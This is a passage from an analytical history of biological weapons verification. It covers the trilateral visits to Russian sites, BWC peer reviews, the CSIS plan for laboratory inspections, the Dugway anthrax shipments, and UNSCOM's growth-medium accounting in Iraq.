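Even so, the teams found evidence of large-scale production in hardened buildings, aerosol test chambers, stricter containment than the current work required, and space for weapons-filling lines. Kelly concluded that the visits had confirmed Soviet violations after 1975, although they produced no "smoking gun". That seems fair, because while one oversized building might be a planner's mistake, the same combination of features at several supposedly civilian plants is hard to explain as vaccine production, particularly when two defectors had independently described the programme. The evidence that Russia was still breaking the treaty in 1994 was much weaker, because the buildings could have remained after the weapons work stopped.

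The Russians made return visits in February and March 1994 to two Pfizer sites and a government animal-disease centre in the United States, and to Evans Medical in Liverpool. Pfizer was so worried about its trade secrets that it let them in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened personally. One of its sites, at Vigo in Indiana, contained the remains of a 1940s plant for producing anthrax and filling weapons. Evans Medical had packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops in the Gulf War. With help from a team of government advisers, it handled the Russian requests comfortably and showed that it had done nothing prohibited.

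Kelly thought the American visits were unlikely to have harmed Pfizer commercially. But the company's reaction alarmed the rest of the industry, and he believed this contributed to the American rejection of the BWC protocol in 2001. The Evans Medical case suggests that preparation would have helped. A government would be sensible to rehearse with its own firms before opening them to foreign inspectors.

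### What reciprocity bought

Russia had a reasonable case for reciprocity. All three countries had the same obligations under the BWC, the joint statement promised comparable visits, and the Russian government would find it easier to ask its secret institutes to admit foreigners if those foreigners had to admit Russians. Kelly concedes that reciprocity kept the process going, but he also calls it the first step in the erosion of Western confidence, because it moved attention away from Russia and gave Moscow a chance to make counter-accusations.

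Because access was reciprocal, the Americans would have to grant at Pfizer any right they demanded at Berdsk, so every concession to American industry also protected Russian laboratories. Equal numbers of visits favoured Russia too, because it had far more sites that raised legitimate questions. A fairer bargain might have applied the same rules of conduct to everyone but based the number of visits on the evidence.

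The talks then turned to military sites. In London in April 1994, the Americans and British gave a confidential account of their own past programmes, but Russia gave none in return. Russia gave a presentation in Moscow that autumn, but it fell well short of what they expected. The parties also worked on "Rules of the Road" for future visits, which would have limited each visit to two days and required both sides to approve its objectives in advance. A host could then have vetoed what visitors wanted to find out as well as which rooms they could enter. The 1992 statement had listed nine subjects for working groups, but according to Hansard (1999), the record of the British Parliament, only one group had met, and only twice.

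No American or British team ever entered a Russian military biological site under the process. Disputes over sites in other countries, and over sites that had been active before 1975, added to the deadlock. Kelly blames much of the failure on Russian secrecy, but also blames a lack of resolve on all sides at a time when Western governments wanted other things from Russia. The last step was a letter in April 1996 from the Russian foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, to his American counterpart, which the United States did not answer.

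### Voluntary peer visits

Some BWC members have since tried a friendlier approach, the peer review exercise, in which a state invites others to examine part of how it carries out the treaty. The visitors may read documents, tour a facility and compare practices. France proposed the idea in 2011 and hosted a pilot in December 2013, with experts from eight countries including China, India and the United States. UNIDIR's *Voluntary Transparency Initiatives* (2024) counts six exercises since then, including the pilot. They varied a good deal. Germany's, in 2016, dealt with military biodefence research and covered one microbiology institute, while Morocco's, in 2017, covered five institutions in three days.

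Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had the best design for visits. They first consulted in writing about the confidence-building returns they had submitted in 2015, then planned to meet and visit declared installations, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). This gave the visitors specific statements to check but confined them to places the hosts had already declared.

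Georgia's exercise was the most contentious, because it followed a direct accusation. The Lugar Center in Tbilisi is a public-health laboratory built with American money, and a US Army research unit works there. Civil.ge's *Russia Speaks against Medical Research Center in Georgia* (2017) reported that the Russian Foreign Ministry had expressed concern about the center. In July 2018 Georgia invited all BWC members to visit. Agenda.ge's *International experts explore the activities of Lugar Center* reported that in the autumn, before the visit, the Russian general Igor Kirillov claimed that illegal experiments there had killed more than 73 people in 2015 and 2016. The head of Georgia's disease-control centre called the claims "unimaginable falsehoods and slander".

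Twenty-three delegates visited the site over two days in November. They could enter every area, including the American unit's rooms, and they read documents and interviewed staff. They wrote in their report, which Civil.ge quotes, that they had "observed nothing that was inconsistent" with peaceful purposes. Russia had declined to take part, according to an American embassy statement in The Messenger, a Georgian newspaper.

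One objection to the visit is that the host chose its date, length and aim. The invitation gave sixteen weeks' notice. According to a United Nations paper on the visit, the main objective was to demonstrate that the centre complied, which is different from finding out whether it did. A tour of laboratories in 2018 was also poorly suited to testing a claim about deaths in 2015, because the visitors would have needed access to patient records, death certificates and the families.

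The objection doesn't make the visit worthless. Giving visitors full access to the American unit would have been risky for a host with something to hide there, and the Soviet Union allowed less at Obolensk. Russia's absence also counts slightly against its accusation, since a government with good evidence of fatal experiments would want its own experts in the building. Russia could reply that attending would have lent authority to a staged tour, but it could have tested whether the tour was staged by sending Georgia a list of rooms and records it wanted to see beforehand and publishing Georgia's answer.

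After the visit, Russia continued to accuse American-backed laboratories in former Soviet states, and in 2022 it called a formal consultation of BWC members about those in Ukraine. Peer visits may do more to win the trust of undecided governments. Iraq, Malaysia and Mali were among the co-sponsors of Georgia and Germany's *Building Confidence through Transparency* (2018), a working paper about the exercise, although co-sponsoring a paper commits a government to little. Some participants in the peer reviews told their hosts or UNIDIR's researchers that they would prefer a formal verification regime.

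Even a series of clean reports provides little evidence about the states that stay away. Hosts could make the visits more convincing without a new treaty. They could let visitors choose rooms by lot on the morning they arrive, accept written questions from governments that refuse to come, and publish a list of everything they declined to show.

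## Examining a laboratory on site

Once the inspectors and the host have agreed on terms, the inspectors must decide how to spend their time inside. The most detailed public plan is in *Resuscitating the Bioweapons Ban* (2004), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. CSIS had brought together fourteen experts with long careers in the American drug and biotechnology industries. One had also inspected suspected weapons sites in Iraq, and another had done so in both Iraq and the Soviet Union.

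The routine inspection is designed for a company that the inspectors presume to be honest. Six to eight people spend about five days on site, look for anything that doesn't fit normal scientific and commercial practice, and try to find out why.

### The briefing and the tour

Under the 2001 draft protocol, the host would have opened a routine visit with a three-hour briefing. In a briefing, visitors learn the safety rules and who is in charge of what, and the host commits to an account of the site's work. But it takes time and encourages visitors to see the site as the host does. The industry experts wanted to keep the briefing short and have inspectors spend about four hours reading floor plans, piping diagrams, the equipment list, the list of microbes on site and the energy supply figures before walking through the site.

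The tour mainly shows what work the laboratory is able to do. The Royal Society's *Scientific Aspects of Control of Biological Weapons* (1994) lists what to look for in a research laboratory, including filtered exhausts, airlocks, apparatus for aerosol experiments and rooms for infected animals. Inspectors who have the drawings can also notice a missing centrifuge or a door that isn't on the plan. Industry experts told inspectors to keep going until somebody stopped them, and to talk to staff along the way.

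A tour shows only what is there that day, and a host can shorten it by delaying the inspectors. One of the experts recalled officials at a foreign weapons site who made the inspectors undress and have their temperatures taken before going in. Inspectors who have worked in such laboratories know how long it takes to put on protective clothing, so they can usually recognise such a delay.

The experts also listed some more unusual warning signs, such as housing on the site, a mostly unmarried workforce, a large number of shredders, a canteen that handles too much food, and staff with dermatitis. They accepted that no single sign is proof, but some would produce constant false alarms. Honest laboratory workers also get dermatitis, because they wear gloves and wash their hands often. The canteen is a better clue because the host has declared how many people work there, and the inspectors can compare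 that number with the payroll and the gate records.

### Comparing the building with its declared use

Containment is probably the most useful feature to compare with a site's declared work, because it costs so much. If the invented vaccine institute has much stricter laboratories than its four pathogens need, it may have built them to allow for future work. Maintenance records can help test that explanation. If technicians have changed the filters and serviced the safety cabinets on schedule, the institute has been running the stricter laboratories, and its director should explain why.

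Inspectors who see an ordinary laboratory with no airlocks learn very little about whether anyone is making weapons in it. Tucker notes in *Verification Provisions of the Chemical Weapons Convention* that the American and British weapons programmes of the 1950s and 1960s used rudimentary containment, and that Iraq later took minimal precautions.

### Records and interviews

The industry experts thought they would learn the most from documents. Their inspectors would automatically read the past three years of deliberately overlapping records, such as purchases, batch records, cleaning logs, timesheets and sales, so that a false entry in one would contradict the others. A secret weapons project would also need records, because its scientists would have to write down what worked to be able to repeat it.

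Discrepancies often have ordinary causes. One expert visited a European plant whose raw materials didn't match its products, and the staff told her the materials were for another product line that wasn't running at the time. An inspector can check such an explanation against the idle line's batch and sales records.

The experts treated missing notebooks as suspicious, but they also treated a perfect set of documents as a possible sign of falsification. An inspector who follows both pieces of advice can find fault with any site. It would be fairer to decide before opening the files which discrepancies would matter, such as a delivery of growth medium that no batch record explains.

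The group borrowed an interview method from Israeli airport security. Up to three inspectors ask the same person the same question at different times, casually enough that the person may not notice the repetition, and then compare the answers. Honest people often give more detail the second time because they assume they explained it badly the first time. The method works well for checking whether technicians know the job they are supposed to do every day.

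The experts also wanted a criminal psychologist to teach inspectors to read body language, which seems much less promising. In 2006 the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled about 200 studies and found that people correctly distinguished lies from truth about 54 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given 50. A technician questioned by foreigners in front of a senior manager could look nervous for many innocent reasons. Inspectors would do better to record what the technician said and check it.

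### What a sample can and cannot show

Sampling can settle questions that the other steps leave open, such as whether the institute has a pathogen beyond the four in its records. The industry experts thought sampling was the most likely way to find a "smoking gun". But they would automatically sample only the finished product at a factory, and would take any other samples only as a last resort.

A positive result can mislead in several ways. One is that the test is wrong, which is why the Royal Society wanted two validated methods for each agent. Suppose inspectors take 50 swabs at an innocent site and their test gives a false positive once in every hundred swabs. They have about a 40 per cent chance of at least one false positive. If they also require a positive result from a second, independent test with the same error rate, the chance falls to about 0.5 per cent.

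A second test protects only against errors in testing. The bacterium that causes anthrax lives naturally in some soils, and if it came in on somebody's boots, both tests will correctly detect it. Tucker therefore recommends control samples, which inspectors could take from the surrounding land.

The site may also hold the organism lawfully. The Royal Society group concluded that inspectors who detect an agent must still judge whether the buildings, equipment, records and interviews fit the site's stated purpose. If the institute has declared a pathogen, its location may matter more than its identity. Traces in the vaccine laboratory mean almost nothing, but traces in the air filter of a building that the institute describes as offices would need explaining.

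A negative result is even harder to interpret, because the inspectors may have swabbed the wrong bench or used the wrong test. Most tests in the 1990s could detect only the agent they were made for, so the Royal Society proposed looking for about a dozen agents that states had already turned into weapons, on the theory that a country new to the field would start with those. A short list was a sensible way to limit costs in 1994, but now that inspectors could use metagenomic sequencing, the case for one rests less on cost and more on protecting the host's secrets.

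Cleaning also makes a negative result harder to interpret. Two of the industry experts were confident that a host could not remove every trace. Tucker is more cautious, but he agrees that DNA may survive routine sterilisation and that a host with less warning is more likely to leave something behind. A clean result after a day's notice is therefore better evidence than one after two weeks. However, inspectors can't tell from a surviving DNA fragment whether the organism was alive last month or ten years ago.

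### Protecting the host's secrets

Besides the risk of losing its production strain, a firm has to worry that material taken halfway through production will reveal how it makes its product. The remedies proposed by the industry experts include the following:

- Inspectors take the finished product from stock already packed for customers, who could analyse it anyway.
- As in chemical inspections, the host's own staff take any other sample while the inspectors watch.
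- They divide each sample into three, for an outside laboratory, the host and a sealed box that neither side can open alone.
- A form that travels with the sample states which tests the laboratory may run, and it may run no others.

The experts themselves had doubts about the sealed box because it would stay at the host's site, where the host could spoil the contents without opening it. They suggested that an independent store might be better, which seems right.

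Limiting the tests has a more serious drawback. One expert said that inspectors who suspect anthrax should test only for anthrax, because sampling is "not a fishing expedition". That protects the firm, but the tests will miss any organism that the inspectors didn't already suspect, and finding the unexpected is one of the main reasons to take a sample.

A better compromise might be to agree a list of dangerous agents in advance, run a broad test on site and report only matches to the list. The firm's own production organism would not appear in the results unless it was on the list. Tucker thought that inspectors could already analyse samples on site without exposing trade secrets, and the Royal Society thought they could do it with portable equipment, a bench, a sink, water and electricity. Reporting only matches would still miss a new agent, so inspectors with a specific suspicion would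 need a way to ask for more information.

### The closing meeting

After each stage of the CSIS plan, inspectors score seventeen aspects of the site, from waste handling to staff training, as 0 for no concern or 1 for a concern. They use the totals to decide what to look at next, which is better than averaging the scores into a verdict.

On the last day, the inspectors show the host a short draft report. The host can respond to each unresolved point, produce more documents and suggest changes to the wording. Its written comments, including any on the inspectors' competence, go into the record. If doubts remain, the host has 30 days from receiving the final report to say how it will resolve them. The inspectors may decide that a site is badly run but gives no real cause for concern about weapons.

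The meeting can settle misunderstandings with little effort. But everyone wants to go home, so inspectors may accept a document produced in the final hour as the answer to a question without checking it. They should list such a document as unverified and record the date they received it.

### What the practice inspections tested

Governments rehearsed inspections several times in the 1990s. After the trials that VEREX considered, Australia held a trial inspection at a production plant in 1996, and Britain and Brazil held a joint practice visit the same year. Negotiators also received Britain's *Report of a visit to a pharmaceutical research facility* (1998). In *The Necessity for Non-Challenge Visits*, Pearson (1997) argued from the experience of the time that the advantages of routine visits far outweighed the disadvantages.

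Practice visits are a good way to find out whether an inspection disrupts a factory or exposes its secrets, but they don't measure well how likely inspectors are to detect a violation unless the organisers plant one.

The CSIS group planned to test inspections in slow stages. The first trial would cover one product at one plant, and development laboratories would have separate trials. Only later would the organisers add surprises such as a locked door with no key, a suspiciously timed fire or a lack of managers to interview. An independent ombudsman and a veteran of the chemical industry's trial inspections would observe both sides. Those earlier trials had helped to persuade American chemical companies that they could accept the Chemical Weapons Convention.

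Starting gently makes sense if companies have to volunteer. But the early trials would reveal little about detection, and many later ones would be needed. If inspectors found a planted violation in ten trials out of ten, their true detection probability could still plausibly be as low as 75 per cent. The organisers would also have to send inspectors to sites with nothing planted, to see how often they made false accusations.

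The group designed these trials but did not hold any. Its members believed that skilled inspectors could tell a real company from a front for a weapons programme. Their experience makes this belief worth taking seriously, but it remained a hypothesis. The members were also not representative of their industry, since its main lobby opposed routine visits.

### The American rejection of the 2001 protocol

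The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001. In the statement that Dando and Whitby (2025) quote, it argued that the text would not improve verification, would "do little to deter" countries seeking biological weapons, and would put national security and business secrets at risk. It also feared that countries such as Iran would use membership of the protocol to argue against export controls, a trade objection that better inspections could not have resolved.

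On detection, the industry experts largely agreed with the criticism of the text. Their plan differs from the routine visits in the draft at almost every point:

| | 2001 draft protocol | Industry experts' plan |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration beforehand | Extensive | Minimal |
| Notice | 2 weeks | 1 week |
| Team | 4 inspectors | 6 to 8 inspectors |
| Time on site | 2 days | About 5 days, or longer if needed |
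| First tour | 2 hours | At least a day |
| Samples | By request, as a last resort | Finished product always; others as a last resort |

The draft allowed eight inspector-days on site, while the experts wanted 30 to 40. They compared the two-hour tour to a school trip. They worried most that inspectors would end a visit by reporting that a site could make biological weapons but that they couldn't tell whether it was doing so, because such a report would harm an honest company much more than a dishonest one.

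Defenders of inspections reply that even modest visits can deter cheating. Tucker argues that declarations and inspections put a cheat at risk either way, because declaring a laboratory exposes it to routine visits and hiding it risks discovery in a challenge inspection. The risk of discovery depends on states being willing to demand challenge inspections, which members of the chemical treaty have not been. Pearson adds that repeated visits show what is normal in a country, so a change would stand out.

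American officials had once made a similar case. In 1994 Donald Mahley, who as ambassador delivered the American rejection of the protocol in 2001, told the other BWC members that a protocol would help by establishing "an official benchmark for identifying discrepancies or ambiguities".

The best reply to concerns about trade secrets is that American drug companies already admit FDA inspectors. The CSIS group counted sixteen similarities between FDA practice and its own plan, and found that its trials would be more of a burden only in the size of the inspection team and possibly the length of the visit. The comparison is fairly convincing about inconvenience but less so about secrecy. An FDA inspector works for the company's own government, whereas a treaty inspector might go home to a country with a competing firm, where a confidentiality agreement would be hard to enforce.

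The plan covers only industry, so it doesn't address the worry about biodefence. Redacting a few lines in a document would not always hide a defence laboratory's weak points from a visitor. The draft gave hosts a good deal of protection, including the final decision on access in an investigation. But a government that used this right often would have looked as if it had something to hide.

The two main American objections to inspections are that they would detect too little and that they would expose secrets. A longer visit with more access detects more but puts more secrets at risk, so the United States could consistently make both objections only if no inspection would detect enough while also protecting enough secrets. That might be true, but somebody would have to test it. Congress ordered such tests in 1999, at companies, government sites and universities, but according to CSIS neither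 the Clinton nor the Bush administration carried them out.

The United States had good grounds to reject the 2001 text as a way to catch cheats, but weak grounds for its broader claim that traditional inspections cannot work in biology. Its allies might have accepted longer visits and a few years of trials. Instead of asking for these, it called in December 2001 for an end to the negotiators' mandate, which removed the forum where members could have improved the text.

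### Dugway and the limits of full legal powers

The United States also inspects its own laboratories, with powers that no treaty inspector is likely to get. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, officials may enter a registered laboratory without notice, examine and copy its records, and suspend its right to work. Registration lasts at most three years, and officials inspect each laboratory at least that often.

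Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, was one of the registered laboratories. Its scientists grew anthrax, treated it with radiation to kill it, and sent the treated material to other laboratories for work such as testing detectors. In May 2015 a company in Maryland found that its sample was still alive. A Defense Department review that July reported that Dugway had sent live anthrax to 86 laboratories in the United States and seven other countries over about a decade. Investigators tested the 33 treated batches still in Dugway's stock and found live spores in 17.

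The review found no single cause. Scientists had no agreed standard for proving that a batch was dead, and Dugway's test could not reliably detect small numbers of survivors. A later Army investigation also described a complacent atmosphere and criticised leaders for playing down earlier incidents. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted 21 incidents between 2003 and 2015 in which American laboratories had failed to kill a dangerous organism completely, while the select agent programme had initially identified only ten.

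Inspectors visited Dugway during those years but had little reason under the rules to look at the shipments. The programme covered live agents, so a batch largely fell outside it once Dugway had declared it dead. Inspectors therefore relied on the laboratory's word that a batch was dead. From the paperwork, they could confirm that the staff had followed their procedure, but not that the procedure worked. In 2017 new rules required laboratories to validate their methods for killing agents and to certify the results.

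A few samples would probably have exposed the problem much sooner. If inspectors had picked five of those 33 batches at random and tested them as thoroughly as investigators did in 2015, they would have had only about a 2 per cent chance of missing every live one. This supports the view of Kenneth Coleman, a microbiologist who told the CSIS group that inspectors should be ready to take samples even when nothing looked suspicious, to check that a fermenter held what the host said it did. He did not persuade the group to change the plan.

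Dugway's failure is weaker evidence about deliberate cheating. Its staff appear to have believed the anthrax was dead, so they had no reason to falsify records or obstruct anyone. But a few surviving spores in a vial are harder to notice than a production line. The case still shows that legal powers do little good when the rules direct inspectors to the wrong thing. GAO found in 2017 that the programme still had not formally assessed which laboratory activities posed the greatest risk. Some scientists and outside experts told GAO that inspectors' checks on vial inventories did little to prevent theft, because a thief needs only a trace of a microbe to grow more.

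## Accounting for materials

Anyone growing microbes in quantity needs growth medium, so inspectors can track it even though counting vials may be of little use. A production plant buys medium by the drum, and each purchase leaves invoices, customs forms and labels. An inspector can add up the purchases and ask where the medium went.

### How a material balance works

The calculation is a subtraction:

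unexplained = acquired − used − destroyed − still held

"Destroyed" here includes anything spoiled, lost or stolen. A positive answer means some material is unaccounted for. A negative answer means the site holds more than its records account for, usually because somebody forgot to record a delivery or overstated how much the laboratory used.

Suppose the invented vaccine institute accounts for five years of growth medium as follows:

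| Entry | Amount | Source | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquired | 1,000 kg | Suppliers' invoices | 10 kg either way |
| Used | 600 kg | Laboratory notebooks | 60 kg |
| Destroyed | 100 kg | Disposal log | 20 kg |
| Still held | 250 kg | Weighing the storeroom | 5 kg |

That leaves 50 kg unexplained. If the four errors are independent, they will partly cancel out, and the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 64 kg. The gap is smaller than the error, so the inspector can conclude almost nothing from it. If all four errors were in the same direction, they could produce a gap of 95 kg at a site where nothing was missing.

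Most of the uncertainty comes from the notebooks, so weighing the storeroom again would do little to reduce it. If the inspector could use batch records to cut the notebook error from 60 kg to 12 kg, the combined error would fall to about 26 kg, and a gap of 50 kg would deserve an explanation.

This arithmetic assumes that any errors in the records are honest mistakes. A manager who has diverted 50 kg can write "50 kg spoiled in a power cut" in the disposal log, and the balance will come to zero. An inspector therefore has to check the evidence for each entry as well as the total.

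### Iraq's denial and the doubts about Al Hakam

The fullest attempt to draw up a material balance for a biological weapons programme took place in Iraq. In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles. It gave Iraq 15 days to declare what it had, and set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check all the declarations except those on nuclear weapons.

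UNSCOM had much greater powers than any BWC inspector would have had under the 2001 draft. According to *UNSCOM and the Iraqi Biological Weapons Program*, a compilation of UN reports by the Federation of American Scientists, it could inspect sites that Iraq had not declared, arrive without notice, read records, interview staff, take samples, install cameras and fly over the country. The Security Council required other governments to help, and kept sanctions and an oil embargo in place while UNSCOM worked.

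Iraq said it had no biological weapons, and in its March 1995 declaration it still admitted only to a small defensive research programme in which ten people had written ten papers. It had also destroyed weapons and documents in 1991 without telling the inspectors, which broke the Council's rules and made Iraq's later claims much harder to prove.

The inspectors had doubts about a plant called Al Hakam, which Iraq said had always been meant to make animal feed. UNSCOM set these out in its April 1995 report, the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995):

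- The plans gave the animal house an expensive air filtration system, suited to experiments with infectious agents.
- Iraq could show no public announcement of what would have been one of the largest plants of its kind in the world.
- No foreign contractor or supplier had ever visited the site.
- Iraq had falsified the paperwork for a fermenter, claiming that it was for another site under another organisation.
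- When inspectors asked for the ventilation plan of a laboratory building, Iraq said that it had lost that page.

Iraq replied that the filters would keep animal diseases from spreading, which is possible. Secrecy was also normal for Iraqi state projects. The false paperwork is harder to explain, because an animal feed company has no obvious reason to lie about where it is putting a fermenter.

UNMOVIC, the commission that later replaced UNSCOM, explains in *Iraq's Procurement Activities* that Iraq's weapons programmes depended heavily on imports. Foreign companies and governments therefore had copies of orders that Baghdad said it could not find, and Iraq couldn't destroy those copies. In autumn 1994 UNSCOM reviewed everything it had and tried to draw up a material balance of the equipment and growth medium Iraq had acquired. This strengthened the suspicion about Al Hakam, and inspectors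 went on to interview more than 50 Iraqis.

### The missing growth medium

UNSCOM found that an Iraqi state purchasing agency had imported nearly 39 tonnes of growth medium in 1988 alone. Inspectors found about 22 tonnes in storage, leaving 17 tonnes missing. A later summary of the case, The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*, puts all imports before 1991 at 42 tonnes and the missing amount at 20 tonnes. The summary describes a paper by Gabriele Kraatz-Wadsack, who ran the biological monitoring.

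Iraq said that the purchasing agency had bought the medium for hospitals, which use it to identify patients' infections, and that the huge quantity was a one-off mistake. But according to Iraq's own declarations, its hospitals used less than 200 kg of such medium a year from 1987 to 1994. At that rate the missing 17 tonnes would have lasted at least 85 years, though the manufacturers guaranteed the medium for only four or five.

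The 200 kg figure needs some caution, because UNSCOM called the declarations behind it imprecise and changing, and a country under sanctions may have used less than its hospitals needed. British export licences provide a rough check. A parliamentary answer in Hansard (1998) lists a licence from January 1992 for 1,095 kg, to control cholera in hospital laboratories. Another answer, also in Hansard (1998), lists 1,670.7 kg for Iraqi hospital laboratories in July 1997. A licence may cover more than one year's needs, and Iraq may have had other suppliers, so neither figure measures annual demand. But even if hospitals had used the larger amount every year, the medium would have outlasted its guarantee:

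| Assumed hospital use per year | 17 tonnes would last | 20 tonnes would last |
|---|---|---|
| 200 kg | 85 years | 100 years |
| 1,095 kg | about 16 years | about 18 years |
| 1,670.7 kg | about 10 years | about 12 years |

Other details counted against the hospital story. Hospitals normally buy medium in packages of up to 1 kg because it spoils quickly after opening, but these imports came in drums of 25 to 100 kg and did not include the types hospitals used most. The health ministry also kept buying its usual small packages, in some cases only months after the purchasing agency had imported over two tonnes of the same product. UNSCOM found evidence of further bulk purchases in 1989 and 1990, so the mistake would have had to happen more than once.

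Iraq said that it had sent the missing drums of growth medium to provincial hospitals, and that rioters had destroyed them and all the paperwork after the war. It had sent none to places without riots, such as Baghdad. None of the hospitals that supposedly lost their stock received any more, although Iraqi warehouses held tonnes of the same medium. When inspectors questioned the delivery documents that Iraq produced, Iraq admitted that it had "recreated" them.

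The gap alone would not have shown that Iraq had made weapons, because a vaccine factory also uses growth medium by the tonne. Falsely claiming to have such a factory might have served Iraq better, but it had said the medium was for hospitals, which inspectors could check. UNSCOM concluded in April 1995 that there was a "high risk" that Iraq had bought the medium for biological weapons and used part of it to make them. This wording was careful, since the evidence at that stage showed a false explanation and a suspicious plant, but no weapon.

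### What broke the denial

UNSCOM had presented its conclusions to Iraq in February 1995, and Iraq had flatly rejected them. On 1 July it admitted for the first time that it had run an offensive programme and had produced biological agents in quantity at Al Hakam. It still denied putting any of them into weapons. UNSCOM told the rest of the story that October, in another United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995):

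| Date in 1995 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4 August | Iraq submits a "full, final and complete" declaration, still denying that it had filled any weapons |
| 7 August | General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, leaves for Jordan |
| 17 August | Iraq withdraws the declaration and admits filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads |
| 20 August | Iraqi officials direct inspectors to a farm, where a locked chicken house contains boxes of documents |

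Iraq had already admitted to producing biological agents when Hussein Kamel defected, though his defection is sometimes credited with exposing the programme. The growth medium was the main evidence that forced this admission, along with Al Hakam and the suppliers' records. The defection mattered more for the second admission, that Iraq had filled weapons with them. Iraq's leaders apparently expected Kamel to reveal the programme, so they revealed it first and blamed him for hiding it.

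Politics also helped. In May the deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, had told UNSCOM's chairman that Iraq would address the biological issue in late June if it saw a prospect of sanctions being lifted. Iraq could still have gone on lying, as it had when it rejected the same evidence in February. But UNSCOM would not give it a clean report while 17 tonnes of medium were missing, so each month of denial delayed any relief from sanctions. Without sanctions, an inspector with the same figures might have waited much longer for an admission.

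The farm contained well over half a million pages of documents, mostly about nuclear work. Only about 200 documents concerned biology, and many of those were reprints from foreign journals. UNSCOM thought Iraq was still withholding other biology documents, including production records.

Iraq later explained the hospital story too. Officials said the state drug-marketing company had covered for medium that the weapons programme had used up, with false papers showing it sent to regions where there had been riots, because nobody would be able to trace it there. For a while the false papers were useful because, if the company had covered for everything missing in June 1991, the amount on its books was the amount the programme had consumed. The figure became much less useful in July 1998, when Iraq said some medium had stayed at Al Hakam.

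### Why UNSCOM could not complete the balance

Iraq submitted new declarations in June 1996 and September 1997. Panels of international experts found them inadequate, and in July 1998 another panel concluded that the latest one could not be verified. UNSCOM withdrew from Iraq that December. *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (Türk and van Walsum, 1999) conveyed UNSCOM's last full report to the Security Council. In the report, UNSCOM wrote that it could not present a material balance for biological weapons because it had "no firm basis for either side".

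Its problems with growth medium show how each entry can fail:

| Entry | What Iraq's figure was based on | What was wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Acquired | A few large orders, which suppliers could confirm | It left out at least 600 kg of imports, and nobody could document local purchases |
| Used | A calculation from the amount of agent that Iraq said it had made | The production figures were themselves mostly estimates |
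| Lost or destroyed | Accounts of theft, spoilage and burning | Iraq had no record of how much, and UNSCOM disbelieved the main theft |
| Still held | An inventory made in 1995 | Many containers were open or mislabelled, and some medium may have come from elsewhere |

Iraq said that it had bought 1,500 kg of peptone, a common ingredient of growth medium, and that it had used 45 kg, lost 705 kg and had 750 kg left in 1991. These figures balance exactly, and UNSCOM thought that somebody had chosen the 705 kg to make them do so. Most of the lost peptone had supposedly been stolen from a school where Al Hakam's staff had stored equipment during the war, but UNSCOM had reason to believe that the school had never held any growth medium.

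UNSCOM's own calculation can be roughly reconstructed. Adding a 100 kg order that Iraq had left out brings the purchases to 1,600 kg. Inspectors destroyed at most 470 kg in 1996. Subtracting that and the 45 kg used leaves 1,085 kg, close to UNSCOM's published minimum of 1,100 kg. But because of the bad labels, inspectors may have destroyed as little as 200 kg, which would make the gap about 1,355 kg. The size of the gap depended mainly on the labels and on whether the burglary was believed.

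In 2004 the US Senate's intelligence committee reported, in *The Nature and Amounts of Iraq's Stored BW Material Remain Unresolved*, that American intelligence analysts did not believe anyone could have stolen growth medium from a place like Al Hakam. But a former inspector told the committee that he found such a theft believable, because guards had abandoned their posts in 1991 and looters do not always have a reason for what they take.

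Across the four main types of growth medium, UNSCOM could not account for at least 2.2 tonnes or so, about 5 per cent of the 42 tonnes imported. The share varied widely by type. It was under 3 per cent of Iraq's declared purchases for one type and more than two thirds of the known purchases for peptone. UNSCOM could not dismiss the gap because it thought the missing medium could have produced agent in quantities comparable to what Iraq had declared.

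Iraq also kept changing its account of its weapons to fit new evidence. It reduced the number of bombs it said it had filled from 166 to 157 after presenting a diary that mentioned the destruction of 157. When laboratory tests on the remains of missile warheads contradicted its figures for two agents, an Iraqi official suggested swapping them. A government correcting honest errors would also change its account, but it would normally have evidence for the new figure besides the test result that ruled out the old one.

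UNSCOM did much better with missiles. Iraq had imported 819 long-range missiles from a single supplier, which gave UNSCOM the serial numbers of their engines and other parts. Iraq had records of where most of the missiles had gone, and inspectors dug up the remains of others. By November 1997 UNSCOM was satisfied that it had accounted for 817. But it could not verify the destruction of seven missiles that Iraq had built itself, for which no foreign supplier could provide serial numbers.

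### How a gap became a stockpile

UNMOVIC, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission, replaced UNSCOM in December 1999 and began inspections in November 2002, nearly four years after the previous inspectors had left. The United States was now treating gaps in the old accounts as evidence that Iraq still had biological weapons. The American intelligence estimate of 2002 cited Iraq's failure to prove that it had destroyed its 157 bombs. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, told the Security Council that Iraq had not verifiably accounted for even a teaspoonful of its anthrax.

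UNMOVIC was more careful but made a similar inference. UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), dated 6 March, reported that inspections had so far detected no banned chemical or biological activity from 1998 to 2002. It nevertheless stated a "strong presumption" that about 10,000 litres of anthrax had not been destroyed and "may still exist". The argument went roughly as follows:

1. Credible information suggested that Iraq had made more anthrax than it declared, and missing growth medium was consistent with this.
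2. Iraq had probably moved bulk anthrax away from Al Hakam before the Gulf War, since bombers might hit the plant.
3. Iraq said that it had destroyed the anthrax at Al Hakam in July and August 1991. But it was expecting inspectors there at any time, so it would have been foolish to bring the anthrax back.
4. Iraq therefore probably did not destroy this anthrax in the way it described.
5. The anthrax might therefore still exist.

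The first four steps are reasonable, though they rely heavily on assumptions about what a sensible Iraqi official would have done. The last step is the problem because, if Iraq lied about where and when it destroyed the anthrax, it might have kept the anthrax or destroyed it somewhere else. The growth medium could not help show which happened, because medium that a plant used in 1990 would be missing from the storeroom in 2003 in either case.

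The United States and its allies invaded Iraq two weeks after the date on the document. The Iraq Survey Group, a large American-led team, then searched the country with access to captured files and detained scientists, and found no stocks of biological weapons. In its main report, published in 2004, the group judged that Iraq appeared to have destroyed its undeclared biological weapons in 1991 and 1992 and had probably destroyed the remaining bulk agent, although it could not document all of this.

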